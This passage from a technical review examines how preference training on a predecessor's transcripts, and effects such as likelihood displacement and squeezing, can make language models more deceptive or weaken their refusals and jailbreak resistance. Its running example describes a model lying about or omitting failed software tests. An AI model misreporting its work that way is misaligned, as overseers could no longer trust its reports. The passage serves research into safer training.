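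Labels can also be wrong, which is a separate problem that affects fresh data too. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, are noisy. They prove that preference training can tolerate many flipped labels if the two kinds of example are easy to tell apart and there are enough of them, but that it needs far more data if the two kinds are hard to tell apart. The argument about old transcripts holds even if every label is correct, since the half-honest reply is better than the lie.

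### Whether the new model is better

The developer may be wrong to assume that the new model deceives less than the old one. If it deceives as much, it can still learn from the old chosen replies. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained several models on either answers from the UltraFeedback dataset or the models' own answers. The same reward model labelled both sets. They measured general quality by win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Zephyr's win rate rose from 8% to 21% with the dataset's answers, but only to 14% with its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rose from 25% to 28% with the dataset's answers and to 34% with its own.

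However, the premise can become true during training. The dataset's answers were the better choice for Zephyr's first round. After that round, a second round on the same answers added only 3 points, while a round on Zephyr's own new answers added 12.5.

A model that deceives less often on average may still write worse replies than the old chosen ones to the prompts in the logs, because those prompts caused trouble before. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) therefore check each pair separately in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*. Before every pass through the data, the current model writes a reply to each prompt, and a reward model scores that reply and the chosen one. If the current model's reply scores higher, they remove the pair from training.

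Morimura and colleagues tried this on the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's in 94% of comparisons with the filter and 89% without it. Plain DPO therefore made the model much less harmful even with the poor chosen replies included, and filtering them out improved it further. This was not a test of old transcripts, though, because the starting model had written three-quarters of the responses.

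### Three responses and a rule

The third premise is about what a training step does. Suppose a model has only three possible replies when a user asks about the software tests: an open lie, a half-truth and an honest answer. The old model gives them 60%, 35% and 5% of the time, and the new one 2%, 8% and 90%. The stored pair prefers the half-truth to the lie. As in the earlier menu of whole responses, each reply has its own logit, and a DPO step raises the chosen reply's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, here 0.5.

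| Model and training step | Open lie | Half-truth | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, before | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Old model, half-truth preferred to lie | 36.7% | 58.2% | 5.0% |
| New model, before | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| New model, half-truth preferred to lie | 1.2% | 12.6% | 86.2% |
| New model, SFT on the half-truth | 2.7% | 17.6% | 79.7% |
| New model, honest answer preferred to lie | 0.8% | 5.1% | 94.2% |

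Raising a logit by 0.5 multiplies a reply's weight by $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$, and lowering it by 0.5 multiplies the weight by 0.61. For the new model, the three weights become 0.012, 0.132 and 0.900, which add up to 1.044, so the honest answer's share falls to 0.900/1.044, or 86.2%. Its logit was not lowered, but its probability fell because the half-truth gained more weight than the lie lost.

The SFT row uses the same multiplier of 0.5 on the gradient $\mathbf{1}[i=y]-\pi_i$. This raises the half-truth's logit by 0.46, lowers the honest answer's by 0.45, and barely changes the lie's. SFT therefore reduces the probability of an honest answer more than the preference step does. It also makes lies slightly more common, because they gain some of the probability that honest answers lose.

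A general rule follows. If a step of size $\delta$ raises the logit of the chosen reply $w$ and lowers that of the rejected reply $l$, the new weights add up to

$$Z = 1+\pi_w(e^{\delta}-1)-\pi_l(1-e^{-\delta})\;\approx\;1+\delta(\pi_w-\pi_l),$$

where the approximation holds for small steps. Any reply outside the pair keeps its old weight, so its probability is divided by $Z$. It falls when $Z$ is greater than 1, which for small steps means when the current policy gives the chosen reply more probability than the rejected one. For a step of any size, the exact condition is $e^{\delta}\pi_w>\pi_l$.

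The old model's honest answers rise slightly, from 5% to 5.05%, because 1.65 times the half-truth's 35% is 57.7%, just under the lie's 60%. After that first step, the half-truth is at 58% and the lie at 37%, and a second step of the same size would cut honest answers to 4.1%. In this example, old transcripts are risky for the new model because it has already stopped giving the rejected reply, not because of their age. The old model reaches the same position after one step of training on them.

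The rule applies regardless of the replies' quality. If a reviewer had wrongly preferred the lie to the half-truth, the new model's honest answers would rise to 91.7%, but its lies would also rise, from 2% to 3.4%. When the honest reply is the chosen one in the pair, training increases its probability directly.

A training step on the same correctly labelled pair can improve one model and damage its successor. In the old model, almost all the lies that the step removed became half-truths, so it helped as long as a half-truth is any better than a lie. In the new model, lies fell by 0.84 percentage points but half-truths rose by 4.63, so the step does net harm if a half-truth is more than about 18% as bad as a lie.

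*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that seems to rule this out, because under it DPO leaves the probability of every response outside the data unchanged. In a softmax model, the logits of those responses stay the same, but their probabilities can still change because all probabilities must add up to one. Morimura and colleagues use the same constraint to argue that a poor chosen reply does more damage than a good rejected one, because making a poor reply more common takes probability from all the good ones, while making one good reply rarer leaves the model many others.

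A better objection to the third premise is that DPO only widens the gap between the preferred and rejected replies, so both may become rarer. Honest answers could then become more common, but they might not, because the loss function does not determine which other replies become more likely.

The three-reply menu also exaggerates the risk in some ways. Running DPO to the earlier margin of 29 would make the new model give almost only half-truths, but real training usually stops much earlier. A stored half-truth is also just one of countless possible texts, so making it more likely need not make half-truths in general more likely.

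Replacing only the rejected replies with fresh ones does not remove the problem. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over a model's own samples is zero, so at the start of training the gradient from fresh rejected replies cancels out, leaving something close to SFT on the old chosen replies. Pan and colleagues derived this for small $\beta$ and tested it by training with fixed chosen replies and fresh rejected ones. On UltraFeedback prompts, this gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 37.6%, against 35.8% for SFT on the chosen replies alone. On a smaller dataset the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. If the chosen replies are half-truths, the result is roughly the most damaging case in the table.

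### A test in machine translation

The closest published test of this argument comes from a team at Amazon, which named the "stale preference" problem in September 2026. The team started with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and human corrections to an older translation system's output. In each training pair, the chosen response was the corrected translation and the rejected one was the old system's raw output. The English-to-Hindi set had 24,000 pairs, which the team had filtered for corrections that made the language more conversational or fixed the punctuation. The English-to-Turkish set had 10,000 unfiltered pairs.

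A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged 5,000 test segments in each language on seven criteria, including accuracy, style, fluency and terminology. The main measure was the share of segments that passed all seven. Company policy kept the absolute rates secret, so the results are given as percentage-point changes from the untrained model.

| Method (English to Hindi) | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
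|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the corrections | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Downward push only | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| Downward push and anchor | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |

DPO had practically no effect. It changed the result by −0.4 points, well within the 1.3-point spread between repeated evaluations, and by −0.2 in Turkish. The old corrections did not help plain DPO, but they did not clearly harm the model either, which is a weaker finding than the argument's conclusion. The experiment may understate the risk, though, because the team tuned each method and chose its stopping point on validation data, which would tend to exclude versions that had got worse.

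The team's own method, also called StalePO, did much better by treating neither response as something to imitate. Its loss has two parts:

$$\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\;+\;\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\;\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)\big).$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, plus a correction described below, and $y_b$ is a response that the new model wrote before training. The first part comes from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who designed it for models that are already better than their data. At the start, when $r_w$ and $r_l$ are zero, it pushes down only the rejected response. Once a gap opens between $r_w$ and $r_l$, it also pushes down the chosen response, but less strongly. In the three-reply example, lowering the lie's logit by 0.5 and the half-truth's by 0.25 would raise honest answers from 90% to 92.4%.

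The second part, an anchor, pushes the probability of the model's own earlier response back up if it falls below its previous level, and otherwise has no effect. The correction inside $r_w$ and $r_l$ adds up, token by token, how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is meant to stop the model from concentrating probability on a few tokens when it takes probability away from the old translations.

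*StalePO* reports that none of the three devices did much alone. With the downward push but no anchor, the model drifted steadily away from its original behaviour. With the anchor but no push, the all-checks rate changed by −0.2 points. Together, the three devices raised the rate by 14.9 points in Hindi and 4.6 in Turkish. Professional translators who checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments found a gain of 13.8 points. They also found that accuracy fell by 3.5 points, mostly because of small untranslated passages. The error bars cover repeated evaluations of a single training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary across training runs.

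The experiment also shows that old reference answers can distort an evaluation. After SFT on the corrections, BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose by 8.4 points, but the share of segments passing all checks rose by only 1.8. The StalePO model produced the best translations but had the lowest BLEU score. A developer could make the same mistake by testing a new model's honesty by how closely its replies matched last year's chosen replies.

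Translation is comparable to safety work in that developers in both fields reuse corrections to a system they have since replaced. But the Hindi corrections were still better than the new model's output in style, which the team wanted to improve, though they were worse in most other ways. In the argument about deception, the chosen reply is less honest than the new model's, and honesty is what the training is meant to improve. StalePO isn't designed for that case, and the paper acknowledges that old corrections offer the method no useful training signal when the new model already beats them on every dimension.

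Deception is also much rarer than a stiff style, and translation leaves a model far less room to choose what to say. In safety training, someone would also have to screen the anchor responses before using them. If the developer samples them from the new model in the example, one in ten will be a lie or a half-truth, and the anchor will protect those along with the honest ones.

### The delta learning hypothesis

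The argument assumes that the model learns to imitate the chosen reply, but it may instead learn from the difference between the chosen and rejected replies. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that pairs of weak responses can improve a stronger model because the model learns from the gap in quality between them (the delta). If they are right, training a model to prefer a half-truth to a lie teaches it to be more honest, and it can become more honest than the half-truth.

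Their simplest experiment closely matches the three-reply example. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averages 5.9 bold section headings per answer, and the aim was to increase that number. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as expected. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading answers raised it to 81.1, so that nearly every word was a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairing answers with three headings each left it at 6.1. The model trained to prefer three headings over two therefore learned that more headings were better, rather than imitating the chosen answers.

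The menu rule cannot explain this. A model that averages about six headings presumably writes three more often than two, so under that rule answers with six should have become rarer. They didn't, because a real model's responses share weights. Training it to prefer three headings over two therefore also changed the probability of six and sixty, which in this case helped the developer.

The result also held for general quality. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, and trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers reduced its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In another test, they trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Its average rose by 0.4 points, even though none of the chosen answers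 were better than its own. Training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered the average by 0.7 points.

The largest experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For about 265,000 prompts, Geng and colleagues took the chosen answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a Qwen model half that size. Tülu's average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. With the institute's own preference data, which relied on much stronger models and about \$10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o, the average was 63.0. The average rose by 2.1 points even when the chosen answers came from a model that scored 11.4 points below Tülu.

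#### When the difference should help

The hypothesis has limits even for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Gains grew as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers widened to about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. When the chosen answers came from a model much weaker than Tülu, gains were smaller than the gap alone would predict. In the two pairings that made Tülu worse, both the chosen and the rejected answers were far better than its own. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, so Tülu may have been unlearning good answers. Old transcripts are unlikely to cause that failure, since the new model is supposed to be better than both answers.

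Pan and colleagues, who trained the same Tülu model, attach less importance to the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. When they improved the chosen answers and kept the gap about the same, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap with the same chosen answers added about 1 point. Both teams may be right, because Geng and colleagues found that better chosen answers help mainly until they are as good as the model's own. Pan and colleagues also found that weak chosen answers can improve one measure and worsen another. In one test on UltraFeedback prompts, pairing low-quality chosen answers with even worse rejected ones raised Tülu's win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%. But on prompts from another dataset, the same kind of pairs cut its score for following instructions from 74.3 to 66.5. The best chosen answers, paired with the same rejected ones, cut it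 only to 72.3.

A theorem by Geng and colleagues helps to explain when the difference should point the right way. They study a simple classifier that divides points into two classes. Each model is a vector $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true vector $\theta^*$. The student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. On average, each update moves the student along $v=\theta_c-\theta_r$, the better teacher's vector minus the worse one's, with both scaled to length one. If $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with $\theta^*$, the student improves at first when

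$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle.$$

The left side is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if both are worse than the student. On the right, $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's vector and of $v$ that are unrelated to the truth. Their inner product is large when the update reinforces errors the student already makes. In many dimensions, two unrelated errors are almost always close to perpendicular, so the right side is usually tiny. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least nine in ten random pairs of teachers will improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

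A model and its predecessor often share training data and methods, so they probably share some faults too. With the accuracies above, and teachers whose errors are unrelated to each other, the formula predicts harm once the cosine between $e_0$ and $e_v$ exceeds about 0.16. Two random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but the cosine for related models could plausibly be well above 0.16.

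A fault that both old replies share equally cancels out of the difference between them, so the danger is a chosen reply that shares the new model's fault when the rejected reply does not. The developer's transcripts could contain such pairs. If the new model deceives by leaving out failed tests, and the old chosen reply is vague and reassuring where the rejected one is false, then the difference points towards the new model's own bad habit. If the chosen reply is a little more open than the rejected one about what went wrong, the difference should help, even though the new model is already more open than either reply.

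So delta learning is most likely to work when the two replies differ mainly in honesty and the chosen one is not far below what the new model would write. Honesty is harder to control than a count of headings, because replies that differ in honesty can also differ in tone, length and confidence. The 81 headings also suggest that the model may overshoot. If it were pushed equally hard towards admitting faults, it might confess to errors it had not made.

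### Evidence from safety benchmarks

No published study appears to have compared safety training on a predecessor's transcripts with safety training on the model's own. *More is Less* (2025) comes close. It examines the pitfalls of using answers from several models in DPO safety training, and mainly measures how often jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) succeed. However, it studies which models supplied the answers and how many there were, rather than whether the model being trained differs from an older version of itself.

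Geng and colleagues tested their Tülu models on six safety benchmarks, although their preference pairs were not about safety. The average score fell from 93.2 before training to 85.5 after training on the Qwen pairs that had done best on general ability, and to 87.3 after training on the institute's own preference data. The models still refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before, so almost all of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, where Tülu had scored 90.1 before training.

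| Source of the pairs | Chosen model's resistance | Rejected model's resistance | Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |

Geng and colleagues explain the largest fall by noting that the bigger Qwen model, whose responses were chosen, is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. That makes sense, but it does not explain the result for the Llama pairs. There the chosen model resisted jailbreaks better than the rejected one but less well than Tülu, and Tülu's resistance fell by 8 points. The argument about old transcripts predicts this pattern, but the delta learning hypothesis does not.

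One of the benchmarks in that average also casts doubt on the argument as an explanation. On Do-Anything-Now, a collection of well-known jailbreak prompts, the Llama model that wrote the chosen answers scored 95.0 and the one that wrote the rejected answers scored 87.0. Tülu started at 87.7 and should have improved by either account, but its score fell to 73.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets shared with the institute's own, may have given the model little chance to learn about safety. If so, Tülu would have lost resistance to jailbreaks whichever models had written the answers.

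## When training a model to refuse makes it comply

DPO can widen the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses while making both less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as occurring when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Other responses must then become more likely. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, for example if the model still refuses but in different words, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

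The argument about old transcripts applies only when the chosen reply is worse than what the current model would write. Catastrophic displacement can happen even when every chosen reply is good.

### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues first produced the effect with one-word answers. They showed a model a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asked if it would say this. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one word as the chosen answer and another as the rejected. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell at one stage from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

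The reversal did not last. After five steps, "Yes" had gained an average of 0.40 in probability across all eight stable runs. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to "no" in lower case with a space in front, which is a different token from "No" but means the same thing. In five other runs, Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". "No" and "Never" were each among the biggest early gainers in only one of these runs, and "Sure" was well ahead in all five by step 25. Training on a single pair of one-word answers can therefore reverse the meaning of a model's answer, but the reversal may be brief.

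The explanation lies in how a model computes its logits. It condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $h$. Each token $z$ has a list of its own, $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product of the two. A DPO step on a pair of single tokens moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, so the logit of every token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

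In the earlier menu of independent logits, a step moved only the logits of the pair. Here it moves them all.

Suppose each list has just two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how emphatic. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction (−1, −1). This lowers the logit of "No" by one unit and "Never" by three, and raises "Yes" by one. If a unit is 0.5, the probabilities change as follows.

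| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No | 80% | 65.2% |
| Never | 5% | 1.5% |
| Yes | 15% | 33.3% |

The loss has gone down because "No" was 16 times as likely as "Never" and is now 43 times as likely. But "Never" is a stronger form of "No", so moving $h$ away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes". Training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which pushes "No" back up, so "No" becomes less likely only when the effect through $h$ is larger.

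### The CHES score

A longer response has one hidden embedding for each token, computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these embeddings for the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

The first term estimates how much training against the rejected response also lowers the probability of the chosen one. The second estimates how much training on the chosen response raises its own probability. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly and that the chosen one is likely to lose probability. The score is an approximation because the exact result has a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each pair of token positions, and Razin and colleagues set them all to 1 after finding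 that most were positive.

To test the score, they ranked pairs from two general preference datasets, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost more probability in each higher-scoring group, without exception in any model, and became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two responses in a pair did not predict displacement. A small correction to a reply is therefore not a warning sign in itself, because the model may represent two texts differently even when they look alike to a reader.

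A developer can compute the score by running the model once over the dataset. The embeddings have to come from the model about to be trained, since a pair that is harmless for one model may have a high score under another. The plain score also tends to be higher when the rejected response is the longer one, because nearly all the inner products are positive and a longer response adds more of them. Razin and colleagues therefore replace the sums with averages when filtering data.

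### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2B-IT refuse more harmful requests. Both models already refused most of them. The training data used about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The model being trained wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them, though choosing at random gave similar results. They then ran DPO for one pass through the data with $\beta=0.1$ and batches of 32, which is about a dozen updates.

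Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. A trade-off with helpfulness is unlikely to explain these drops, since refusal was the only aim of the training.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. For example, when prompted to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, Llama refused twice in slightly different words and offered other help both times. After training, it wrote the email. This is the same effect as in the "No" and "Never" example, but with whole sentences instead of single words.

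Some pairs contained two compliant responses, so the data sometimes rewarded compliance. That cannot be the whole cause, because when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, refusal rates fell just as they had on the full data. They also fell when both responses in every pair were compliant. The developer's pair of a half-truth and a lie is closer to this last case, since both replies are deceptive.

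Razin and colleagues compared three remedies: adding an SFT term for the chosen responses to the loss, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and replacing the models' own responses with "gold" ones from SORRY-Bench, which various other models had written and people had labelled.

| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
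|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the model's own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| The same with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen refusals still became less likely. The probability they lost must have gone mostly to other refusals, so the displacement was benign. A fall in the chosen log-probability therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become less safe.

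The filter kept only 5% of the 370 pairs, or about 18. That is less than one batch, so the filtered models also had much less training. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the failure back.

#### Who wrote the harmful pairs

The model wrote both responses in the pairs that caused the failure just before training, so those pairs were as close to on-policy as a fixed dataset can be. The gold responses came from other models and did not cause this harm. The failure therefore does not require off-policy data, and a developer who replaces last year's transcripts with new samples may still see it. A model that already behaves well will often produce two good responses to the same prompt, which is the kind of pair that caused the failure here.

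The experiment does not show that other models' responses are safer to train on. Every gold pair contained a refusal and a compliant response, whereas most of the models' own pairs contained two refusals, and this difference may matter more than the source of the responses. The learning rate was also five times lower for the gold data, because Razin and colleagues used the highest rate at which training stayed stable for each dataset.

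They do not claim that displacement usually has such effects. DPO has made many models better at following instructions, so the displacement in those cases was probably benign. The harm is easy to see when training refusals, because a response that does not refuse is often a harmful answer.

### Squeezing probability into the likeliest reply

Probability can also move from the preference pair to other responses because the rejected response was already rare. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Under the softmax gradient given earlier, penalising one response raises the logit of every other response in proportion to its current probability, so the logit of the most likely response rises most. If the penalised response is rare, reducing its probability frees very little, so the most likely response gains probability mainly from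 all the others.

Suppose the new model usually leaves failed tests out of its reports, and the developer penalises the lie from last year with a push of size 1.

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the failed tests | 60% | 68.3% |
| Reports every result | 30% | 25.3% |
| Gives a vague answer | 9% | 6.2% |
| Claims to have run tests that never ran | 1% | 0.2% |

The lie loses less than one percentage point, while the omission gains more than eight. The penalty has made the new model's own form of deception more common and full reports rarer. If the full report had started at 60% instead, the same penalty would have raised it to 68.3%. Whether squeezing helps or harms depends on whether the model's most likely response is safe, not on how the pair is labelled.

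The example overstates the effect because DPO also raises the probability of the chosen response. This cancels the boost to other replies until the chosen and rejected responses diverge. After that, only the penalty acts on the rest of the rejected response.

This makes off-policy rejected responses risky. A response sampled from the current model consists mostly of tokens that are likely under that model, while one from an older model may contain many unlikely tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, gives this as a reason why on-policy DPO tends to work better. This advantage can fade during training because a fixed rejected response becomes less likely with every update. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where samples come from the model being trained but its output distribution can still be very uneven.

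Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's data or UltraFeedback. During DPO, the chosen response, the rejected one and paraphrases of both all became less likely. To find which tokens had gained probability, they recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Concentrating probability this strongly can make a model repeat itself, and it reinforces whatever habits the model had before training.

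The proposed remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses first, so that the rejected ones are no longer rare when DPO begins. The extra SFT made the model slightly worse at first, but after it had gone through four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its responses to those of a normally trained model in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 did so in 60%. For safety data, the remedy would mean teaching the new model to imitate last year's lies and then relying on DPO to remove them, which seems unwise.

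#### When the likeliest response is a refusal

Safety training can also make a model safer while lowering the probability of the chosen responses. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) gave eight open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters general SFT, then DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses from a public dataset. The chosen responses became considerably less likely in Gemma-2-9B, but its rate of unsafe responses on SORRY-Bench fell from 38.3% to 5.6%. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 2.0% to 11.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 1.9% to 29.9%. Much of the probability that the chosen responses lost seems to have gone to refusals.

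This is the opposite of what happened to Razin and colleagues' models, although both groups of models started out giving safe responses to most of SORRY-Bench. If squeezing towards the most likely response were the only effect, both groups should have ended up refusing more. The content of the pairs explains the difference better. When a pair contains two refusals, penalising one of them weakens refusal in general, whereas penalising an unsafe response does not. The models and training methods also differed, so the comparison is loose.

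### Changing the loss

Many researchers have tried to prevent displacement by changing the loss. Limiting the gap is not enough to prevent it. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, refusal rates also fell with IPO, a variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap instead of an ever wider one.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out when the chosen response loses probability. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the weights that a loss gives to the upward and downward pushes. The chosen log-probability then changes at the rate

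$$d_w\lVert s_w\rVert^2-d_l\langle s_w,s_l\rangle.$$

DPO gives the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one the same weight, so the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$ exceeds $\lVert s_w\rVert^2$. This comparison is the CHES score with gradients in place of hidden embeddings. Giving the upward push more weight can prevent the drop, but too much weight makes the rejected response more likely as well. For example, if the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the chosen one's and their cosine is 0.8, the upward push needs between 1.6 and 2.5 times the weight of the downward one. The paper's method, reward calibration, adjusts the weights during training to bring their ratio into this range. It improved general performance in several settings.

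Cherednichenko and Klypa's loss, Suan, has been tested more directly on safety. It makes two changes to DPO:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l)+\tau\big)\;+\;\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\big(\tfrac12\Delta(y)\big).$$

The first term compares the two responses under the current policy alone, without the reference model. Unlike DPO, it starts with almost no weight on pairs where the model already gives the preferred response a much higher probability than the rejected one. This is useful for old transcripts containing bad responses that the new model is now unlikely to give. The second term pulls the probabilities of both responses back towards their original values with a bounded force. One weakness is that long texts have low log-probabilities, so the loss can treat a pair as learned merely because the rejected response is long.

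| Result across the eight models | After SFT | DPO | Suan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses on SORRY-Bench | 37–42% | 3–6% | 8–16% |
| Refusals of harmless requests on OR-Bench | 2% | 11–45% | 3–5% |

Suan kept the chosen responses close to their original probability and avoided most of the needless refusals, but it left the models somewhat less safe than DPO did. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings but used published defaults for the other methods, so the comparison may favour Suan.

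Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, also adjust the two pushes, but for a different reason. They measure how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about each response. They expect the model to overfit to the response with the larger reduction, so they weaken the push on it. If the reduction for the chosen response is twice that for the rejected one, the upward push gets a weight of 0.52 and the downward push 1.48. They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs and measured how often each responded safely to plain harmful requests (StrongReject) and to requests with an automatically generated attack string added (GCG).

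| Model and test | Before | DPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, plain requests | 80.5% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2, attack strings | 97.4% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Mistral, plain requests | 47.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| Mistral, attack strings | 77.0% | 65.3% | 81.8% |
| Vicuna, plain requests | 67.5% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Vicuna, attack strings | 75.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% |

Ordinary DPO made all three models safer on plain requests but made two of them easier to attack, so a developer who tested only plain requests would have missed the damage. The balanced version improved both results for every model. This is some evidence against the view that training needs to protect the chosen response's probability. On unsafe prompts, the figure tended to be higher for the safe response, so the method usually weakened the push to raise that response's probability and strengthened the push to lower the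 unsafe one's. According to Chen, Wu and colleagues' formula, that should make displacement worse.

Other proposals act on particular responses or tokens. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces the push on a rejected response only once it has become extremely unlikely, much as the tapered rule does in reinforcement learning. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement largely to a few outlier tokens and adds a term that acts mainly on low-probability tokens. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the similar pairs that a CHES filter would discard, but does not apply the DPO loss to them. Instead, it makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. The method improved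 win rates on general benchmarks for models from several families.

The safety results for Suan and balanced DPO come from models of at most 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. StalePO tested its anchored loss, which has a similar purpose, on a 120-billion-parameter model, but only for translation.

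## What transcripts teach besides the labelled behaviour

A label such as "honest" or "deceptive" applies to a whole reply, but training changes the probability of every token counted in the loss (the quantity that training minimises). Those tokens include the reasoning before the answer, the words that set the tone, and any earlier messages the developer leaves in. A developer can therefore label every transcript correctly and still teach the model something unwanted. This differs from likelihood displacement, which moves probability to responses outside the data, because here the unwanted behaviour is in the training text itself.

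### Which tokens carry loss

Developers choose which tokens to train on with a loss mask. Each token $y_t$ gets a weight $m_t$ of 1 or 0, and the SFT loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t m_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

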